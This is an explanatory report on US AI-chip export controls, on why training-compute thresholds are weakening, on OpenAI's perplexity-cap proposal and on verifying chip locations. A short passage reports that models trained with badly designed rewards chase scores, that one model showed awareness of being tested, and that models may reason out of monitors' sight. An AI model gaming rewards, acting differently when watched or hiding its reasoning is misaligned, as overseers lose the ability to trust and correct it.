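In December 2023, Nvidia released a slower version of the RTX 4090 for China, the RTX 4090 D, rather than notify the bureau of RTX 4090 sales there. The RTX 4090 D has 11% fewer cores and a TPP of about 4,700, so it needs neither a licence nor a notification. Its successor, the RTX 5090 D, has a TPP of about 4,750, compared with 6,700 for the ordinary RTX 5090. In August 2025, Nvidia cut the RTX 5090 D's memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes and its memory bandwidth from 1,792 to 1,344 gigabytes per second.

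When adding up results in 32-bit precision, the RTX 4090 D trains at about 147 trillion operations per second, about the same as the H20. The H20 is a data-centre product because it has four times the memory and about 14 times the link speed. The 2023 limits don't measure memory or link speed, and the rule relies instead on how the manufacturer designs and markets the chip.

Nvidia had tried to make the same distinction between gaming and data-centre chips, for commercial reasons. In December 2017 it changed the licence for its GeForce drivers, the software that its gaming cards need to run, to forbid use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Nvidia said it had not designed the cards to run around the clock in server racks. The ban also protected sales of its data-centre chips, which cost several times as much.

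But a software licence is only a contract. The driver doesn't check whether it is running in a data centre, and the 2017 wording did not define the term. Cloud companies such as Runpod openly rent out RTX 4090s. A customer who fills a server hall with gaming cards may break Nvidia's terms, but this doesn't change the cards' export classification, which depends on what the manufacturer intended. The exemption is safest for the largest training runs, where gaming cards are a poor substitute, and weaker for small models and fine-tuning, which fit on a few cards.

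### Case-by-case licences for the H200

Until the end of 2025, officials reviewed applications to send upper-tier data-centre chips to China under a presumption of denial. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence for the chips it covers, but officials now review applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the data-centre company Introl, gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X narrowly qualifies, with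 a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit speed gives it a TPP of 60,000, nearly three times the limit.

The rule also limits a company's shipments of a product to China to half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. A faster chip can therefore be easier to export than a slower one that is scarce in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

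The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year, but the trade has been small. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. It had still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

### The AI Overwatch Act

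The bureau can change its review policy without a vote in Congress, as it did in January 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks introduced in April with bipartisan support, would put the limits into law. The bill sorts data-centre chips into two groups.

A "covered" chip needs a licence for sale to China or another country of concern, and Congress must have at least 30 days' notice before officials approve the licence. The definition includes the existing TPP and density limits, and also covers any chip whose memory bandwidth reaches 1,400 gigabytes per second, whose link bandwidth reaches 1,100, or whose combined total reaches 1,700. The H20 is covered on memory bandwidth alone.

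Officials would have to refuse every application for a "restricted" chip, meaning one with a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The H100 and H200, with a density of 19.4, fall just outside this definition. Blackwell Ultra has two dies, each no larger than about 858 square millimetres, so its density is at least 35. Half a Blackwell Ultra would be just as dense, so a manufacturer could not avoid the ban by selling the chip in smaller pieces.

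The bill is stricter on chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026. For these, the ban begins at a TPP of 4,800, or at 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia could apply to sell the old H200 but not a new chip of the same speed. A new chip similar to the H20 would fall outside the ban but would still need a licence because of its memory bandwidth. The bill would address redesigns like those of 2022 and 2023 better than any earlier rule, at least for data-centre chips.

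The bill is looser than the 2023 rule for gaming cards. It excludes every chip not designed or marketed for a data centre, whatever its TPP, though the bureau's own rules would still apply to an RTX 5090. It also excludes central processors, such as Intel's server chips with matrix instructions.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). In July, Senator Jim Banks' office announced that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The Senate bill also contained the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, and the White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export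 controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

As of 4 December 2026 the Act was not yet law, and negotiators had not published the final defence bill. Eastland's sources said congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act with minimal changes. Eastland described a ban on Blackwell-class chips lasting at least 18 months. The April bill had no end date, but it would have stopped the bureau from changing the technical limits until 24 months after the government sent Congress a national AI strategy. The 18 months may be a shorter version of that 24-month wait. Negotiators have dropped chip provisions from defence bills at a late stage before. The previous year's final text left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025).

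### The trade-off in setting the limits

Companies that commented on the 2022 rule complained mostly about the work of complying with it. One told the bureau that only a small group of experts could fully understand the rule and that smaller firms would refuse legal sales to be safe. Another estimated that exporters would have to check or mark tens of millions of items. The bureau denied that the rule was so hard to understand, but it simplified the calculations in 2023.

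A fixed limit also affects more ordinary products each year. Nvidia's top gaming card had a TPP of about 2,300 in 2020, 5,300 in 2022 and 6,700 in 2025. The RTX 5080, the next card down, has a TPP of about 3,600. If the limit for consumer chips stays at 4,800, cards of that class could pass it within a generation or two. In 2023, the bureau invited comments on how to exclude from the controls more chips that are of little use for large-scale training.

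Higher limits make it easier to replace a few fast chips with many slow ones. At 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 21,700 H20s to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, compared with 3,250 H100s. At 400 watts each, the H20s would draw nearly four times as much power as the H100s. The 2023 limits therefore made a run of this size more expensive, but a large company that could buy H20s in bulk could still do it, especially since the H20 has the H100's fast links. The density limits also stopped Nvidia from offering the same speed on cheaper, smaller dies.

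Chipmakers also argue that strict limits help their Chinese competitors. Nvidia and AMD lobbied against parts of the Overwatch Act on the grounds that broad restrictions would speed up China's development of its own chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article, calls this the best argument against the bill, because keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. The argument could be right even though both companies have sales at stake. It depends on whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips, a question the April bill would require the government to answer in its national AI strategy. Officials would have to refuse every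 licence for a covered chip until two weeks after Congress received the strategy.

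## Why cheaper and more dispersed training weakens compute thresholds

Compute thresholds depend on training compute being a fair guide to what a model can do. It is becoming a less reliable guide because better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. A model can now fall below a threshold that an equally capable model would once have exceeded. Newer training methods also let a developer spread a run over several sites, which can make rules based on cluster size less effective.

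Falling prices don't change how many operations a training run uses, but they let more developers afford runs above a fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number of new ones rising every year. A fixed threshold can therefore cover many unremarkable models while missing some of the most capable.

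### Fewer operations for the same capability

The training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, according to Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, first had to compare models released years apart. No single test can do this, because early models score near zero on hard tests and recent ones score near 100% on easy tests. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted them all to one equation:

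score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because the models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit puts all of them on one scale, even pairs with no benchmark in common.

The next step separates the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

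C = k log F + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, which gives the annual saving in compute:

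exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP will need only 10^25 after about 15 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years). This estimate depends heavily on which Llama family it is based on.

| Source of k | Fall in compute per year | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5-fold | 17 months |
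| Llama 2 | 4-fold | 20 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 20-fold | 9 months |
| Average of the three | 6-fold | 15 months |

Each family has only four models. Allowing for statistical error as well, the annual fall could be anywhere from nothing to 50-fold. A 50-fold fall would shorten the wait to seven months. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. They also had to assume that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large runs.

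The cost in dollars falls by at least as much. At Nebius's H100 price, 10^26 FLOP costs about $320 million. Fifteen months later, the same capability would cost about $32 million at the same hourly price, or about $19 million if rental prices fell in line with improvements in the price-performance of new chips.

### Frontier models under 10^26 FLOP

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave direct evidence of this on 4 December 2026. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish clarified in a post, relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that the total includes reinforcement learning.

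Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in that thread, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that an equivalent model would take about 10^26 with methods developed since. This is an outsider's estimate, but if it is right, California's threshold would have caught Fable 5 and could miss an equivalent model trained with the newer methods.

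Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in early 2025 to Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI. According to a note by Mollick that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, the company told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It added that future models would be much bigger.

Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run passing 10^26 FLOP. Ho and colleagues' figures suggest a smaller role for algorithms. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and better methods at constant compute would account for about 0.3 of that, a little over half. But their method relies on public estimates of training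 compute, and McCandlish says outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's. If that was already true of earlier models, the real share due to algorithms is higher.

A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model" under California's SB 53, however capable it is. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

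David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and favour well-funded ones. He argued partly that this is about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later undercuts that comparison, at least for most Claude models. The worry about costs is reasonable for a rule that covers everyone, but much weaker for one limited to large developers.

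### Recent models on a gaming card

In 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, such as an RTX 5090, could run open models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It measured this with standard benchmarks, and cautioned that the lag may be somewhat longer in everyday use because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The best large open models, which need more than one card, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index.

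The gaming-card result is about running a model that somebody else trained on a much larger cluster. But a model that fits on one card may never have come near a legal threshold. At 4.5 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 18 of the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory. By the 6ND formula, its developer would need 52 trillion training tokens, more than three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, to reach 10^25 FLOP. Once the developer has published the parameters, duties that apply at training do not bind the people who run the model.

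### What training totals leave out

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as coding problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. California and the EU count this compute toward their thresholds. But an operation used for reinforcement learning can add far more capability than one used for pre-training, and the total doesn't show how a developer divided its compute between the two.

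Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. But 机器之心 reports that they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Almost all of that improvement must have come after pre-training. The wider trend is similar. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length, the highest score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

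OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a very large pre-trained model, but Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP if it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT releases, but OpenAI broke that pattern.

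A distilled model gains much of its parent model's ability, but the European Commission doesn't count the parent's compute in the distilled model's total. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Following includes more than distillation, since a developer close behind the leader can also copy methods the leader has already proved, or train on the same tasks. A follower's total is low partly because it leaves out compute that other developers used.

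Fine-tuning can change what a model does while adding little to its total training compute. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to Ansari.

Computation at the time of use doesn't enter the total at all. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose it solves a problem on 5% of attempts and a program can check each answer. Over 50 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is

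1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Running a model takes little compute compared with training it. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly 8 × 10^17 FLOP to generate a million tokens, about 47 million times less than its training took. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens training-compute thresholds, since a model below the threshold could match the capabilities of models above it by using much more compute when it runs.

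Extra attempts help much less, however, if nothing can check the answers. The same paper notes that gains level off until researchers find ways past each plateau, and that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. Counting the compute used to run a model toward the legal threshold would also be awkward, because whether the model crossed it would then depend on what each customer did with it.

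### Training across distant sites

In an ordinary large run, the copies of a model combine their corrections after every step, which for Meta meant about every six seconds. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, showed that the copies can go much longer between exchanges. Each copy trains separately on its own text for many steps. The system then combines the overall changes in the copies' parameters into one update and sends the updated model back to every copy. The update also carries over some of the direction of earlier ones, which helps smooth out differences between the copies.

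With eight groups of chips, DiLoCo matched ordinary training on a standard set of web text while exchanging 500 times less data. It also kept working when groups dropped out or joined partway through. The original experiments used small models, so it wasn't clear whether the method would work for larger ones. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) later tested how DiLoCo's performance changes with model size and found that the method held up as models grew.

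DiLoCo reduces traffic only between copies of the model, so each copy still needs its own set of chips with fast links between them. In Meta's arrangement, one copy of Llama 3.1 405B took up 128 H100s.

The larger public training runs conducted over the internet remain far below frontier scale. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from November 2024, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens with machines on three continents, using 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 used, but a twentieth of the European threshold.

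Spreading a training run over several sites doesn't reduce the compute it uses, so a threshold on total compute still applies. But it makes rules based on the size of a single cluster less reliable.

### Are thresholds still useful as a first filter?

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the "relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in Ansari). A threshold written into law will therefore go out of date, and Hooker thought such rules would probably fail to reduce risk.

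Two months earlier, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They see compute as a first filter that picks out models that deserve a closer look. Regulators then use other tools, such as tests of what a model can do, to decide how much regulation it needs. Compute suits this job partly because developers can estimate it before a training run begins, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler consider it a mistake to ask whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, since regulators can use both.

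This defence works well against the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, because a closer look can clear them. It works less well against the complaint that a threshold misses dangerous models, because nobody is required to examine the models below it. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence that a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss such models. The EU is better protected because its threshold is lower and it can also designate models that fall below it.

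Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), give another reason to keep watching the largest developers. Better efficiency lets a small developer train a model that only a large developer could afford before. But a large developer can apply the same improvement to its much bigger cluster and move further ahead. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, will tend to appear first at the companies with the most compute.

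On this view, overseeing the biggest developers gives governments warning of what smaller ones will be able to do later, and time to prepare defences. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach it about 15 months after the leader. The argument is weaker for capabilities that are dangerous even when others have better ones, such as help with making a weapon, because the leader's continued advantage doesn't stop followers from reaching the same level.

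### Moving the threshold or regulating the developer

A threshold that changes over time could stay up to date, but legislators would have to decide whether to raise or lower it. It has to rise if it is to keep covering only the largest models as developers train bigger ones. A rule could do this by covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Legislators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models with a given level of capability, because the compute needed to reach that level falls over time. If it falls sixfold each year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 would have to drop to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 4.6 × 10^23 after three, and it would reach more small developers each time.

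Heim and Koessler call "effective compute" a highly promising alternative. It is a model's training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year, so that an efficient run counts for more. But the multiplier is hard to agree on. Ho and colleagues' range of 1 to 50 times a year would compound to between 1 and 2,500 times after two years, and the gains of developers with secret methods may differ widely from the average.

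Another option is to regulate the company rather than the model. SB 53 does this in part, since only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes moving further away from compute thresholds, with a company's annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger for regulation.

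Kaplan's account of Anthropic's compute strengthens the case for a spending test. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company can therefore keep every run below 10^26 FLOP and still spend enormous sums on chips. But a spending test would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, so it would need a compute or capability test alongside it.

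### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring how well a model predicts text. Pre-training loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

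Perplexity reflects algorithmic progress that a count of operations misses, because a better method lowers the loss even if the compute stays the same. Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, reports that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the loss curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted the code sample was small.

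Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

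Kaplan also thinks loss would be easy to manipulate. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer could adjust its training to raise the loss without harming the product. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would notice anything that crude, but say it may be unclear what counts as cheating when a developer changes its training objective for other reasons.

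Kaplan also objects that a cap on pre-training would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four recent models of increasing size. Scores, where lower is better, improved from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is thin support for the objection, as Kaplan partly concedes, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. Stronger pre-training also carries a risk, because it can let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down where a monitor can read it.

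Larsen and colleagues add that developers could keep finding better algorithms under a cap. The unused improvements would accumulate, and a developer that later broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could advance very quickly. They still support the proposal because they think even a temporary delay is useful and developers could tighten the standard over time.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and developers would wait before using a new model to help build the next one. All of this requires access to the models. Officials who know how many chips a company has can calculate the most compute it could have used, but not how well its models predict text or write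 code.

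## Verifying where chips are

Export licences name a destination, but US officials have no reliable way to confirm that a chip stayed there. According to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, smugglers usually declare a permitted destination, often in Southeast Asia, and then ship the chips on to China. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but court cases and press investigations describe the same route. Location verification means any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is.

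### How many chips reach China illegally

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It started with the export side, listing the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported in 2024 and 2025. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.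 Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Epoch AI then discounted the allegations, since some may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and scaled up the rest to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters most. Epoch AI assumed that about 25% of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. If 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged smuggling really happened, the true total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and about 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI repeated this kind of calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input and got a median of about 530,000.

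For the other estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the chips each one sells. It assumed that there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI gave the export-side estimate more weight when combining the two, but the result is still closer to 700,000 because averaging lets the few very large values in each simulation raise the median.

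Other researchers have reached similar totals. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from the think tank too.

Nvidia, by contrast, called the known diversion "insignificant" in October 2026 and described it as tiny compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's list, in which the publicly alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of the capacity China bought legally or made itself. But courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and the Super Micro indictment explicitly alleges only that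 $510 million worth of servers reached China.

### Timing a reply from the chip

The leading proposal is ping-based verification, which uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. It works like this:

1. The chipmaker stores a secret key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but can't produce them.
2. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
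3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't prepare the answer in advance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

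If a chip's reply to a landmark takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip look more distant, but can't make a distant chip answer sooner than the signal can travel. For example, a reply to a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds rules out every city in China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer.

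It doesn't show where the chip is, though. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance, and a chip across town from the landmark could easily take 5 milliseconds to answer over a poor connection. A slow reply is therefore weak evidence of anything. Using several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must lie within the maximum distance of all of them. IAPS's 2024 study *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the precision of timing methods at 10 to 1,000 kilometres.

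That is good enough for a data centre in Malaysia but may not be for one near China's border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. The system would therefore need landmarks very close to some data centres, and IAPS acknowledges that deciding where to put them isn't trivial.

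The fibre speed is also only a practical limit, because radio signals travel faster through air, at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. This raises the strict distance limit for a 5-millisecond reply to 750 kilometres. Some timing methods narrow the range by comparing the delay with what is normal for internet traffic over a given distance. These methods are easier to mislead, and IAPS warns that an owner with a private fibre line could get messages through faster than normal traffic.

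A more basic weakness is that the timing locates the secret key, so officials have to assume that the key is still inside the chip. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by measurable characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

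Pings also work only when a chip is switched on and connected, so they can't track it through a port or a warehouse. US authorities have covered some of that gap by secretly putting tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Once a chip is in use, landmarks would have to repeat the check regularly, because each reply is evidence only of where the chip was at that time.

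### Satellite positioning, registries and inspections

Satellite positioning is much more precise than timing, but that precision is not very useful if the chip's owner can fake the result. The ranges below come from IAPS, except for inspection.

| Method | Precision | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Cheap to fake, and unreliable inside data centres |
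| Nearby mobile masts or Wi-Fi | 50 to 500 metres | Relies on insecure public networks and usually needs an added antenna |
| Timed replies to landmarks | 10 to 1,000 kilometres | Needs many landmarks and a protected key |
| On-site inspection | The exact building | Needs trained staff, and the owner may stage what they see |

For export control, officials mainly need to know which country a chip is in. They can often determine this from timing measurements using software alone, whereas signals from GPS or mobile masts may not reach the middle of a server hall.

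A chip registry is a central record of each chip's serial number, buyer and permitted location. Officials can compare its entries with the results of a ping or an inspection, though the registry can't detect a false entry by itself. It also makes large-scale fraud harder, because a smuggler has to account for every serial number and can't use one chip to stand in for hundreds. A registry requires each chip to have a unique identity that software reads correctly. Nvidia had to fix an error in its monitoring software that gave duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips, according to the release notes for *Fleet Intelligence*.

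Inspection seems the most dependable method because a person can enter the building and count the chips, but its record so far is mixed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the smugglers used false paperwork and empty server shells, and shipped the real hardware on after inspections. Epoch AI's list of diverted chips also includes 2,400 from an order so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. But the Megaspeed allegations rest partly on the gap between the number of chips Nvidia counted and the number Megaspeed imported. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed in November 2026 and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there.

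An inspector doesn't have to check every chip if the choice is random. If a tenth of the chips on a site's list are missing or fake, the chance of finding at least one among 30 chosen at random is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

This assumes that the test can distinguish a working chip from an empty shell, for instance by making the chip sign a number, and that the owner gets too little warning to bring in chips from elsewhere.

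### What location checks would cost

IAPS concluded in 2024 that a software-only timing system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is about the price of 38 H100s. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, is more cautious, finding that the US government could introduce location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost".

Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. IAPS estimated the cost of the timing system alone. CSET had in mind a system in which inspectors also follow up suspicious results and one organisation tracks where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. The bigger system is a better guide to the cost of enforcement, because a failed ping shows only that something may be wrong.

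CSET compared the methods on accuracy, security, how well officials can verify the result, and how easily they can repeat the check. It preferred a central ping system, backed by physical inspections, over video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software. Pings become more economical than inspections as the number of chips grows, because a landmark can test thousands of chips without anyone visiting them.

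CSET expects such a system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that limit their value, and it thinks the debate has largely overlooked them. One problem is false alarms. If officials monitored a million exported chips and 1% failed to respond in a given month because of repairs, network faults or retirement, they would have 10,000 chips to account for. Many would share a server or a building, which would reduce the work, but someone would still have to investigate. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which would probably get the job, has extremely constrained resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

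If Congress goes ahead, CSET recommends that the bureau let companies choose their own methods at first, then either mandate what works best or keep the choice open. A single body, either the bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party, should be responsible for reporting any chip found outside its intended location. Otherwise responsibility could be lost each time a chip changes hands. CSET would also have a third party certified by the bureau run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia, for instance, would have one if it alone decided whether its best customers had passed verification.

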